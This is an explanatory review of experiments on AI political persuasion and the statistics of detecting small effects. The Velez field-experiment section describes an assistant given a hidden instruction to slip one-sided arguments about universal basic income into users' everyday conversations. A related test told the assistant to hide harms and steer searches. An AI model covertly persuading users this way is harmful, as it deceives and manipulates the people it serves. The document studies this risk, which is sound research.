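Most evidence on AI persuasion still concerns attitudes, and the largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 British adults on Prolific, covering 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

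Conversations moved attitudes an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a statistical model to find the most persuasive combinations of AI model, training and prompt, which had an average effect of 15.9 points. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, while a chat with the same model moved them about 9. Between 36% and 42% of the chat's effect remained a month later.

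Exclusions and dropouts are unlikely to have distorted these averages much. Participants had to pass a short writing test before treatment, so removing those who failed should not have biased the comparison between conditions. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after assignment, and there was some evidence that the rate differed between conditions. When Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues assumed that these people had kept their original opinions, the main results barely changed.

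The 9.4-point shift in opinion and the 12.8- and 19.7-point rises in petition signing are in different units, so we can't conclude from them that AI changes behaviour more easily than opinions. An average shift of 9.4 points on a rating scale could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot. A 12.8-point rise in signing means about 13 more signatures for every 100 people. In the second petition experiment, support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD while signing rose by 19.7 points.

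### What payment buys

Researchers pay participants for their time as well as their answers. At £12 an hour, the average seven-minute petition chat costs about £1.40. The second experiment gained roughly one extra signature for every five people in the treatment group, so each extra signature cost about £7 in payments for the conversation alone. In the first experiment, each cost about £11. A campaign that does not pay its audience needs another way to hold people's attention for seven minutes.

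Readers' attention may matter especially for AI messages. In the experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI's replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for elite debaters. Reading one takes more than a minute at an ordinary pace. When the researchers restricted the AI to short messages at human speed, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Unpaid readers might skim the long replies or close the chat, and the AI could then lose much of its advantage.

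Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues offer some evidence that participants were interested and not just doing a job. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, yet they averaged seven turns and nine minutes. But panel members may also keep going because they expect a task to last as long as advertised, or because they worry that a researcher will reject a hasty submission. The referee of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* similarly suggests that people on a survey platform who expect to complete a task may be more open to new arguments.

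The researchers largely accept this limit. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues describe their participants' attention as partly captive and warn that such engagement may be hard to achieve outside a paid survey. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues make the same point about their conversations, which had a median length of 14 minutes in the attitude experiments. Their results therefore show how a conversation can affect people who are already having one, but estimating how many people would start one unpaid requires a different kind of study.

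### Doing what the researcher seems to want

Participants may also sign or donate because they think the researcher would like them to, which psychologists call a demand effect. Giving the control group a neutral chat removes part of this effect, because both groups see the same signing page and any general wish to be helpful should affect them equally. But only the treatment group has heard a chatbot argue for the petition. If the appeal in the petition example convinced nobody, but 3% of the treatment group signed because they inferred that the researcher hoped they would, the result would look the same as a real 3-point effect.

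Such compliance was fairly burdensome in the petition experiments, because participants had to give a name and an email address and agree to receive emails, rather than just tick a box. However, the researchers did not store these details, which protected participants' privacy but would have made it hard to check afterwards whether the names and addresses were real.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues also told the chatbot to hide its aim, but some participants may have known it already because the debriefing after the first experiment had explained that experiment's purpose. If nobody took the same experiment twice, the totals imply that about 3,200 people took both, or roughly a third of the second sample. Random assignment spreads these people across both groups, so the comparison between groups is still fair. But they could guess the chatbot's aim more easily, and may have complied or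 resisted as a result. Comparing the effect on returning participants with the effect on newcomers would help show whether this mattered, and would be safe because people's history was fixed before assignment.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues reply to the general objection with their follow-up survey. Five to ten months after the attitude experiments, the AI's effect was still 1.9 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and they argue that people who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would not show lasting change. This is good evidence that some of the original change was real. But the effect had been 12.9 points immediately after the chat, and the follow-up cannot show how much of the decline came from persuasion fading and how much from participants having first answered out of politeness. It also doesn't support the donation result, which had disappeared by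 the follow-up.

Comparing the AI with the canvassers gives better evidence on donations. The canvassers asked for money for the same charity, in the same study, from people who had the same reasons to please the researchers. If participants gave only because they felt they were supposed to, the canvassers should have raised about as much as the AI, but the AI raised more than three times as much. A demand effect could still explain part of the gap if the AI made its request more clearly or more often. A researcher could test this by telling a random half of each group that the researchers expect people to donate and the other half that they expect people to refuse. If donations hardly differed between the halves, demand effects would probably be small.

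### Cheap actions

Signing a petition takes a minute or two, and participants donated from a small bonus they had just received. Both teams acknowledge that these actions require little of participants and that the effects may differ when more is at stake, such as when voting, making a large or regular donation, or deciding about vaccination.

In an exploratory analysis, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that the effects on behaviour were concentrated among people who had already supported the petition. The chatbots seem mainly to have got people to do something easy for a cause they already liked. That effect is useful to a campaign with many inactive supporters, but the finding is weak evidence that a chatbot could get opponents to act against their views.

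## An eight-week field experiment with natural exposure

Velez and colleagues built a working AI assistant to find out how often such an assistant gets the chance to persuade people in everyday use, and what happens when it does. In the study, 3,160 people used it for eight weeks, mostly for their own purposes. For some of them, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved attitudes by 0.034 SD, about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation.

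### The four-week run-in and the three groups

Velez and colleagues recruited by email from voter files rather than from an online panel. They invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Democrats made up 52% of the participants eventually randomised, compared with 39% of registered voters in those states.

For the first four weeks, everyone used the assistant without any instruction about UBI. It offered web search and voice conversations, and users could import their preferences from another chatbot. The researchers paid people to complete weekly tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to make using the assistant a habit. Average trust in the assistant rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale. In most panel experiments, by contrast, participants first use the chatbot a few minutes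 before it tries to persuade them.

The run-in also let people lose interest before assignment. The researchers randomised only those who were still active, so the result describes people who kept using the assistant. On 4 August 2026, the researchers divided them into three groups:

- **Treatment group (1,422 people).** The assistant had the hidden instruction for eight weeks.
- **Control group (1,106 people).** The assistant had no hidden instruction.
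- **Open-persuasion group (632 people).** The assistant had no hidden instruction, but the final survey included one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against the participant's view of UBI.

Participants in all three groups earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations, on any subject. They averaged about 64 conversations each over the eight weeks.

The hidden instruction told the assistant to watch for conversations about jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, mention UBI in passing, and add one or two sentences for or against it. The assistant could do this at most once per conversation and had to leave UBI out if no opening arose. A second AI model checked each mention, and if a closing paragraph about UBI seemed forced, the software deleted it before the user saw it.

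In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about UBI, had a short chat, and answered the questions again. The chat was about autumn for everyone except the open-persuasion group. The first answers measure the effect of the hidden instruction, and the second answers measure the effect of the open conversation. The open-persuasion group had used the same assistant as the control group until that chat, so the researchers could combine the two groups when estimating the effect of the hidden instruction.

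### Low exposure and the features added in September

Velez and colleagues chose UBI partly because it is relevant to many everyday conversations. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on their platform and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. They expected nearly everyone in the treatment group to encounter UBI at least once.

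After five weeks, only a third had. Before the launch, the researchers had replayed 100 opening messages from the run-in to test the assistant. It raised UBI in 30% of those conversations when told to argue for it and 23% when told to argue against it, compared with about 3.4% in live use. The run-in tasks had included researching economic data, which probably created more openings to mention UBI than people's own questions did.

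On 9 September, the researchers added an economics story to the assistant's daily news digest. A week later, they added suggested conversation starters on economic and financial topics. By the end, 60% of the treatment group had had a conversation that mentioned UBI. The researchers estimate that reaching the same share without these features would have taken another 11 weeks.

Every group received both features, which kept the comparison fair. If only the treatment group had received them, reading about the economy might have changed that group's views of UBI even if the assistant had never mentioned UBI. But the features make the 60% exposure rate less natural, because the assistant steered users towards economics and the users were paid to keep talking to it.

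Only 3.4% of conversations mentioned UBI, but they reached 60% of the treatment group because each person had so many conversations. A small share of conversations can also reach many people in ordinary chatbot use. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports political content in 3.3% and 3.9% of conversations in two large collections, and 18.7% in a third. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September 2026 were about elections or voting. At that rate, someone who has 20 conversations a week would have about five such conversations a year, although a few politically interested people probably account for many of them.

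### Eight weeks of hints against one conversation

| Comparison | People | Effect on support for UBI, in the direction argued (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction v. unmodified assistant | 2,566 | 0.034 SD (−0.000 to 0.069) |
| Open conversation v. chat about autumn | 1,406 | 0.36 SD (0.305 to 0.412) |

The first row is the ITT. It is statistically significant only on a preregistered one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the expected direction. In weekly surveys with one of the three questions, the researchers detected no effect in any week and saw no sign of one building up. On a yes-or-no version of a question about paying adults $1,500 a month, the hidden instruction moved opinion by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

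To estimate the effect on people who saw an argument about UBI, Velez and colleagues divided the ITT by how much assignment increased exposure. They counted people as exposed if the assistant had argued the assigned side in at least one conversation. Assignment raised the share of people exposed by 51 percentage points. Dividing the ITT of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives a CACE of about 0.068 SD, allowing for rounding (95% confidence interval 0.000 to 0.136).

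The 51 points differ from the 60% for three reasons. First, a conversation could mention UBI without arguing the assigned side. When told to argue against UBI, the assistant often began by acknowledging its benefits. Second, the 60% covers everyone assigned to treatment, while the 51 points cover only people who answered the final survey. Among everyone assigned to treatment, 44% had a conversation that argued the assigned side. The share was higher among survey respondents, presumably because people who had stopped using the assistant also tended to skip the survey. Third, the 51 points are the difference between the treatment group and people with the unmodified assistant, about 1% of whom also had such a conversation.

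The ITT comes from survey respondents, so the exposure rate has to come from them too. The definition of exposure is debatable, because a balanced mention of UBI might also have changed some people's minds. If it moved them in the direction the assistant was meant to argue, 0.068 SD is too high. Dividing by 0.60 instead would give about 0.057 SD, still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

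### Whether the arguments were too rare or too weak

If the arguments had failed only because they were rare, people who encountered one should have changed their views about as much as people in the open conversation. The ITT would then have been about 0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 SD, but the observed ITT was less than a fifth of that.

By this calculation, the effect fell by roughly half because half the treatment group never encountered an argument, and then to about a fifth of what remained because the arguments were weak. Velez and colleagues recognise both causes, but their conclusion stresses how rarely persuasive conversations occur. The weakness of the arguments appears to have mattered more. This comparison is approximate, because the people who encountered an argument may not be typical of everyone in the study.

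The assistant's arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named UBI, compared with 212 in the open chat. They also appeared while the user was trying to do something else. The length comparison is post hoc, meaning the researchers did not plan it before collecting the data. In another post hoc analysis, the effect was 0.057 SD among opponents of UBI and 0.022 SD among supporters. The open chat moved supporters more than it moved opponents, so supporters were not more stubborn. The effect among supporters may have been smaller because the assistant argued against UBI less often and more hesitantly than it argued for it.

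#### Predicting who would be exposed

Because participants influenced how often UBI came up, Velez and colleagues predicted each person's exposure from their conversations in the run-in period before assignment. They replayed these conversations with the hidden instruction switched on and counted how often the assistant would have argued its side.

In the treatment group, people with more predicted openings did have more persuasive conversations, averaging 1.87 in the top third and 0.78 in the bottom third. But the effect was no larger for them. It changed by −0.003 SD for each SD increase in predicted openings (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.038).

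This result rules out the possibility that each extra conversation had the same effect as the open one, which would have produced a difference of about 0.39 SD between the top and bottom thirds. Repetition could still have a small effect. If the small overall effect had grown in proportion to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third. Assuming the predictions roughly followed a bell curve, the confidence interval includes differences of up to about 0.08 SD. People who often talk about money and work may also be harder to persuade about UBI, which would hide a benefit from repetition.

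#### Timing

The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, but in the field experiment the assistant's last argument might have been weeks old by the time of the survey. In a post hoc analysis, they included only the 24% of survey respondents whose conversations had offered an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before they finished the survey. Among these respondents, the ITT was 0.099 SD and the CACE was 0.14 SD, about two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. When the researchers extended the period to seven days, the ITT fell to 0.059 SD.

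Velez and colleagues warn against treating these estimates as causal, because participants' behaviour after assignment determined who was included. Assignment did not change the average number of openings, but different kinds of people may have had them in each group. In a related analysis, the assistant also mentioned UBI in only 11% of conversations with an opening, so many of the included participants had probably not seen an argument that day.

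An earlier test on the same platform offers better evidence of fading. During the run-in, the researchers randomly assigned all 4,423 enrolled people to an assistant that argued social media is good for mental health or to one that gave a balanced account, then paid them to discuss the subject. The one-sided assistant moved attitudes by 0.17 SD. The effect was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant after about nine weeks. If the effect of the open conversation about UBI faded at the same rate, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.21 after three weeks and 0.06 after nine. The tenfold difference is therefore between an effect measured right away and one that had partly faded.

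Velez and colleagues use the social media test to argue that a hidden instruction can persuade people once they are discussing the subject. This is fair, but the test is weaker evidence for the effect of the UBI instruction, which was much gentler. In the social media test, the assistant was told to make the strongest case it could, avoid volunteering any harms, and steer web searches towards favourable evidence.

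The models were able to persuade people about UBI in a separate experiment with 1,000 people on Prolific. One open conversation moved attitudes by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2, the assistant's default model, and by 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5, which users could select instead. Both effects are larger than the 0.36 SD in the main study, so the size of the effect may depend on who participates, even when everyone has an open conversation.

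### Missing answers and changes of plan

About 19% of participants did not answer the final survey, far more than in most of the panel experiments, but response rates were almost identical across groups, at 81.2% in both the treatment and control groups and 81.3% in the open-persuasion group. Velez and colleagues also tested whether 20 characteristics recorded before assignment predicted response differently across groups, and found no evidence that they did (p = 0.56).

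The hidden instruction also gave people little reason to leave, and participants assigned to it used the assistant about as much as everyone else. People who skipped the survey had probably seen few arguments about UBI. If the instruction had no effect on them, the ITT for everyone assigned would be about 0.81 × 0.034 = 0.028 SD.

The researchers registered their analysis plan the day after the treatment period began, before collecting any outcomes. They list six departures from it. One was adding the economics features. In another, which concerned the predicted openings, they replayed only the first four turns of each conversation and did not confirm that the prediction worked until about 11 hours after the final survey had opened. By then they had already seen preliminary results. Those results could not have changed the outcome of the check, which used only conversation logs, but the researchers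 no longer had the safeguard of running it before seeing any results.

The most serious departure was cancelling a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first. The researchers cancelled it because the initial effect of the hidden instruction was so small. This does not bias the results they had already collected, but the second survey would also have shown how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, and so whether the tenfold difference remained.

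### Receiving a message and accepting it

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) is one of two earlier papers by the researchers that help explain why the setting matters so much. Following the political scientist John Zaller, it divides persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message and then accept it. Panel experiments mostly measure acceptance. Multiplying the share of people who receive the message by the average effect on those recipients gives the average effect on everyone, which is the CACE calculation in reverse.

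Chen and colleagues measured acceptance in two experiments with 10,417 people on Prolific. In the first, a chatbot increased support for letting undocumented immigrants pay lower, in-state college fees by 0.36 points on a five-point scale, and a three-minute video of a teacher increased it by 0.35. After five weeks, both effects were still about 0.2 points. On three issues in the second experiment, the chatbot did no better than real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds.

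They then estimated what it would cost to reach people outside an experiment. They paid Meta, Facebook's parent company, about $200 for adverts that invited people to talk with a chatbot. The adverts reached 14,523 accounts and produced 55 conversations in which the person wrote anything. A second campaign offered people $1 to take part.

| Way of reaching people | Cost per person reached | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
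|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chatbot, through an unpaid Meta invitation | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chatbot, through a Meta invitation that paid $1 | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The effects are in percentage points of support for the policy, and the last column is the cost divided by the effect. A chatbot conversation costs about 50 times as much as showing someone an advert, but it looks cheaper per persuaded voter because Chen and colleagues assume it is 100 times as effective.

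In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the adverts and chatbots performed about equally well. To arrive at that assumption, they instead asked 12 experts how much of a video's effect in a survey would survive if it ran as a YouTube advert. The median answer was 14%, but Chen and colleagues used the lowest, 1%, and did not reduce the chatbot's effect at all. With the median answer, the advert would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbots.

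The chatbot figures also benefit from a loose definition of a conversation. In the paid Meta campaign, 59% of people said nothing to the chatbot. The $53 estimate counts everyone who wrote at least one message, and requiring two messages would raise it to about $73. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the unequal assumptions and stress that chatbots would be hard to use on a large scale. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so persuading 5% of them would mean persuading only 5,500 people.

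Acceptance has since improved. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. The four models in its first experiment raised support for the same immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign advert.

Better models do not persuade people who ignore them. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to exchange text messages with voters. Only 1.7% of the targeted voters replied. Even if support had shifted by 20 points among those who replied, the average shift across all targeted voters would have been about a third of a point.

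### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Their results clearly support a narrower claim, that using the 0.36 SD effect of an open conversation to predict the effect of a few hidden sentences in everyday use would give an estimate ten times too large.

The results are much weaker evidence about the largest effect a determined company could achieve. The researchers deliberately used a restrained instruction and did not train the models to be more persuasive. A company could train its assistant to persuade or have it rely on biased sources. It could also continue for years, although the weekly surveys give no sign that the effect would grow.

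Other features of the study probably made persuasion easier. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, and politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas, so Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. Payments and the added economics features also created more opportunities for persuasion. But participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them wary.

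The researchers argue that a company could not push much harder without its users noticing. Even with the restrained instruction, people in the treatment group were 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say that the assistant was trying to persuade them. They also reported being 0.11 SD less willing to keep using it or to recommend it to a friend, but their actual use did not detectably fall. They sent about four fewer messages per person than the control group over eight weeks, with a 95% confidence interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. However, participants were paid to use the assistant, which might have kept some from leaving.

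An experiment could test this argument directly by randomly assigning people to a gentle instruction, a forceful one or none, without paying them for each week of use. If the forceful instruction persuaded more people but drove many of them away, users' reactions would limit hidden persuasion. If it persuaded more people and they stayed, 0.034 SD would be a poor guide to the risk.

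## How many participants a small effect needs

In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, the hidden instruction moved opinion about a tenth as far as an open conversation did. Detecting an effect a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many participants, because random error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. A study large enough to measure the effect of an openly persuasive chatbot may therefore be far too small to measure the effect of a subtle one.

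### The 2.8 rule

On the usual two-sided 5% test, an estimate is statistically significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates scatter around the true effect in a bell curve whose standard deviation is the standard error. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of all estimates would fall short, so the study's power, its chance of detecting the effect, would be only 50%. To reach the conventional 80% power, the true effect must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

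Bloom (1995), in *Minimum Detectable Effects*, gave this quantity its name, the smallest true effect that an experiment has a good chance of detecting. For an outcome in SD units and *n* people in each group, the standard error is √(2/*n*). Setting the effect *d* equal to 2.8 × √(2/*n*) and solving for *n* gives

*n* per group ≈ 15.7 / *d*².

| True effect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
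| 0.36 SD (the open conversation about basic income) | 121 |
| 0.20 SD | 393 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 |
| 0.034 SD (the hidden instruction) | about 13,600 |

Paying £1.40 for each seven-minute chat would cost about £340 in the first study and about £38,000 in the last. The last study would also need about a quarter of Prolific's active members in the United States. Researchers who want 90% power need about a third more participants.

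In the petition example, the standard error was 1.14 percentage points, so the minimum detectable effect is 3.2 points. The true ITT of 3 points is slightly smaller, which gives the trial a power of about 75%. For 80%, each group needs

2.8² × (0.17 × 0.83 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 0.03² ≈ 2,280 people.

The minimum detectable effect refers to the true effect, but people often mistake it for the smallest estimate that can be statistically significant. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* points out that any estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero is significant, which in the petition example means any estimate above 2.2 points.

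### What non-exposure costs

If half as many people open a message, the ITT is half as large. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so it quadruples if the outcome varies as much as before. Bots that ignore the message dilute the effect in the same way. In the basic income experiment, assignment raised exposure by 51 percentage points, and the estimated effect on people who encountered an argument was 0.068 SD. If everyone had encountered one, with the same average effect, about 3,400 people per group would have been enough, a quarter of the 13,600.

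Dividing the ITT by the exposure rate doesn't recover the lost power, but a placebo design recovers some of it. In the petition example, with 1,200 readers in each group, the effect is 5 points and the standard error is 1.70, so the minimum detectable effect is 4.8 points. Power rises from 75% to 84% with the same 4,000 recruits.

The next table shows how many people the researcher must recruit per group to have 80% power as the share of readers changes. The signing rates of readers and skippers stay fixed.

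| Share who open the text | ITT | Recruits per group, comparing everyone | Recruits per group, placebo design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 points | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 60% | 3 points | 2,280 | 1,820 |
| 30% | 1.5 points | 6,410 | 3,640 |
| 10% | 0.5 points | 39,500 | 10,900 |

Cutting exposure from 60% to 30% multiplies the sample in the third column by 2.8 rather than four, because people who skip the message rarely sign, so outcomes vary less in a group with more of them. With a placebo, halving exposure only doubles the number of recruits needed. The placebo's advantage is small in a paid panel where most people read what they are given, but large for a message that nine in ten people ignore.

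### What baseline answers are worth

People who supported a policy before a conversation mostly still support it afterwards. Much of the variation in final answers therefore exists before assignment, and researchers can remove it with a regression if they measure attitudes beforehand. If *r* is the correlation between the baseline and final answers, the regression leaves 1 − *r*² of the variance, and the study requires only that fraction of the participants it would otherwise need. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the sample, and a correlation of 0.9 cuts it by about four-fifths. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues adjusted for each participant's pre-conversation attitude.

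The World Bank's *Back-of-the-envelope power calcs* gives a version of the formula that allows for both adjustment and unequal groups:

minimum detectable effect = 2.8σ√(1/*N*₀ + 1/*N*₁)

Here *N*₀ and *N*₁ are the sizes of the control and treatment groups, and σ is the SD of whatever variation remains after adjustment.

The basic income experiment shows how much adjustment can reduce the sample needed. Velez and colleagues compared 1,154 people in the treatment group with 1,412 others. For an outcome with an SD of 1, groups of this size would give an unadjusted standard error of about 0.040. The researchers reported a standard error of 0.018 after adjusting for six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income, as well as several other characteristics. This implies adjustment removed about four-fifths of the variance, since (0.018 / 0.040)² is about 0.2.

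That share is calculated from the published figures, not reported by Velez and colleagues. It is probably somewhat too high, because they averaged three standardised questions and scored the answers towards the side the assistant argued, and both steps would usually make the SD smaller than 1 even before adjustment. The formula itself fits their separate test about social media, which used no adjustment. It predicts a standard error of 0.037 for 2,922 people, and they report 0.037 to 0.038.

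The study's standard error was 0.018, so its minimum detectable effect was about 0.05 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, the study would have needed about 2,800 people per group, more than it had but far fewer than 13,600.

Adjustment helps less with yes/no outcomes. When Velez and colleagues recoded the answers to one of their questions as support or no support, the standard error was 1.36 percentage points. Without adjustment, it would have been at most 1.98 points, its value if the answers were evenly split, so adjustment removed at most about half of the variance.

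Adjustment helps even less when the outcome is a one-off action such as signing a petition. Participants have no earlier score for signing that petition, so researchers have to use related measures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues adjusted for earlier support for the petition and its organisation, and in their first experiment for interest in charity. Such measures may identify people who are more likely to sign without predicting which of them will. In the petition example, readers are at least four times as likely to sign as skippers, yet knowing exactly who is a reader would remove only about 6% of the variance in signing, because most readers don't sign either.

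### Choosing the effect to look for

The researcher has to choose an effect size for the formulas before knowing the true one. A good starting point is the smallest effect that would change a decision. Suppose a campaign spends 10p to show the appeal to one person, and each extra signature is worth £5. The appeal pays for itself if it raises signing by at least 2 percentage points. Detecting a rise from 14% to 16% takes about 5,000 people per group.

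A small pilot study is a poor source for the expected effect size. With 50 people per group, the standard error is 0.2 SD, so only an estimate above 0.39 SD would be significant. Suppose the true effect is 0.1 SD and the researcher goes ahead only if the pilot result is significant. A sample size based on the pilot's estimate would then be at most about 100 people per group, and the main study would have about 11% power.

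Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, also object to basing the calculation on the smallest important effect, because it may be much larger than any effect that is likely to exist. They recommend using outside evidence about plausible effects. It makes sense to consider both numbers because they serve different purposes. If the campaign needs 2 points but similar messages have usually achieved half a point, a trial with 5,000 people per group can still show whether the appeal is worth paying for. It will probably not detect the effect itself, and the researcher should know that before paying for the data.

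Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, are the obvious source of plausible effect sizes, but those on AI persuasion differ widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 12 estimates from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. *AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) used a system of AI agents to find studies on a similar question, extract their results and pool them. It included 20 estimates from eight studies, five of which were also in the earlier analysis. Velez and colleagues cite a third source, a continually updated review of trials on how generative AI affects the accuracy of people's beliefs. Its average for conspiracy theories comes from nine trials.

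| Pooled comparison | Average effect | People per group to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| AI v. human persuaders (Hölbling and colleagues) | 0.02 SD (−0.05 to 0.09) | about 39,000 |
| AI v. human or other non-AI messages (Taherinezhad and colleagues) | 0.14 SD (0.06 to 0.23) | about 770 |
| AI conversations about conspiracy theories (cited by Velez and colleagues) | 0.45 SD | 78 |

Taherinezhad and colleagues regard the first two averages as broadly similar because they differ by less than 0.2 SD. That may be reasonable for judging whether an automated system works, but the difference changes the required sample size about fiftyfold. Some of the difference arises because the two analyses included different studies. The automated system wrongly included one that measured which messages people preferred rather than whether they were persuaded.

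Even a correct average may not apply to the next study. In the analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, about 76% of the variation between estimates reflected real differences between studies rather than chance, compared with 88% in the automated analysis. If the 12 estimates in the first analysis had equal weight, their published confidence interval would imply true effects of roughly −0.2 to +0.2 SD in individual studies. In both analyses, small studies tended to give different results from large ones, which can happen when small studies are published mainly if they find an effect.

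The first analysis is also out of date. Its search ended in May 2025, and the newest models it covers are from the Claude 3 family. But in the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the AI clearly outperformed professional canvassers and elite debaters. A researcher planning a study now would do better to start from a few recent experiments with the same kind of message, comparison and outcome, and to calculate the sample needed to detect effects well below those found in them.

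### Why significant results from small studies mislead

An underpowered study usually misses the effect. When it does find one, the estimate is nearly always too large, because only a large estimate can be significant in a small study. Gelman and Carlin measure the problem by imagining that researchers repeat the same study many times, and then looking only at the significant results. For a true effect *D* and a standard error *s*, the chance of a significant result is

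Φ(*D*/*s* − 1.96) + Φ(−*D*/*s* − 1.96),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *z*. The second term covers results that are significant in the wrong direction. Dividing it by the whole sum gives the share of significant results with the wrong sign. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates, ignoring their sign, divided by the true effect.

Applied to the petition example, where the true ITT is 3 points, the method gives these results:

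| People in each group | Chance of a significant result | Average size of significant estimates | Significant results with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 75% | 3.5 points | almost none |
| 500 | 26% | 5.9 points | 0.2% |
| 100 | 9% | 12.3 points | 6% |

With 100 people per group, an estimate has to exceed 10 points to be significant, so every significant result in the right direction is more than three times the true effect, however carefully the researcher ran the study.

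Getting the direction wrong is a serious risk only when the effect is tiny compared with the standard error. Suppose a researcher tests a hidden instruction whose true effect is 0.034 SD on 200 people per group, without baseline measures. Only about 6% of such studies would find a significant effect. The significant estimates would average 0.24 SD in size, seven times the true effect, and one in six would have the wrong sign.

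Gelman and Carlin apply the method to a published study that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle (p = 0.035). Opinion moves little during presidential campaigns, so they considered 2 points a generous guess at the true difference. If the true difference is 2 points, a significant result from such a study would have the wrong sign 24% of the time and would exaggerate the difference almost tenfold on average.

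Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a "rhetorical tool"*, argues that these calculations of sign and magnitude errors don't help researchers design or interpret studies. One alternative he suggests is to teach people about the critical effect size, the smallest estimate that would be significant, which can be calculated without guessing the true effect. In a reply published with the post, Gelman defends the calculations as a way to understand what happens when people pay attention only to significant results.

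Both sides accept that selecting significant results from small studies inflates effect estimates. As a quick check, a reader can look at the critical effect size, which is the smallest estimate that would have been significant. If it was 0.4 SD in a study of a short AI-written message, a significant result is weak evidence of the effect's size. The reader can then use Gelman and Carlin's method to calculate how much a significant estimate would exaggerate each true effect they consider plausible.

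### Comparing models, strategies and subgroups

Many researchers want to know which AI model persuades best, or which people a model persuades most. Both questions require comparing effects, and the difference between two effects is usually smaller than either effect. Suppose one model raises the signing rate in the petition example by 3 percentage points and another raises it by 2.4. A study needs about 2,280 people per group to show that the first model works, but about 61,000 people per model to show that it is more persuasive than the second.

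The second petition experiment had about 1,000 people for each of its eight strategies and 2,000 in the control group. This was ample for comparing each strategy with the neutral chat, because the effects ranged from 16.2 to 23.7 points. But if half of the participants signed, the minimum detectable difference between two strategies would be about 6 points before adjustment. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found good evidence that the strategies differed overall (p = 0.002), and the best and worst were 7.5 points apart. The order of those in between is mostly uncertain. For example, making concrete plans raised signing by 21.2 points and building up commitments raised it by 20.6, a difference that would take over 100,000 people per strategy to detect.

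They also found no correlation between a strategy's effect on attitudes and its effect on signing (*r* = 0.18). The sample for this correlation is the eight strategies, not the 9,950 people, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about −0.6 to +0.8. The strategies that change minds best could still be much better than average at winning signatures. The first experiment had 15 conditions, which narrows the interval only to about −0.5 to +0.5.

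Testing many strategies also makes it more likely that at least one result will be significant by chance. The strictest common correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With eight tests, the 2.8 in the formula becomes about 3.6, and the study needs about 63% more people. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues used a milder correction, which reduces power less.

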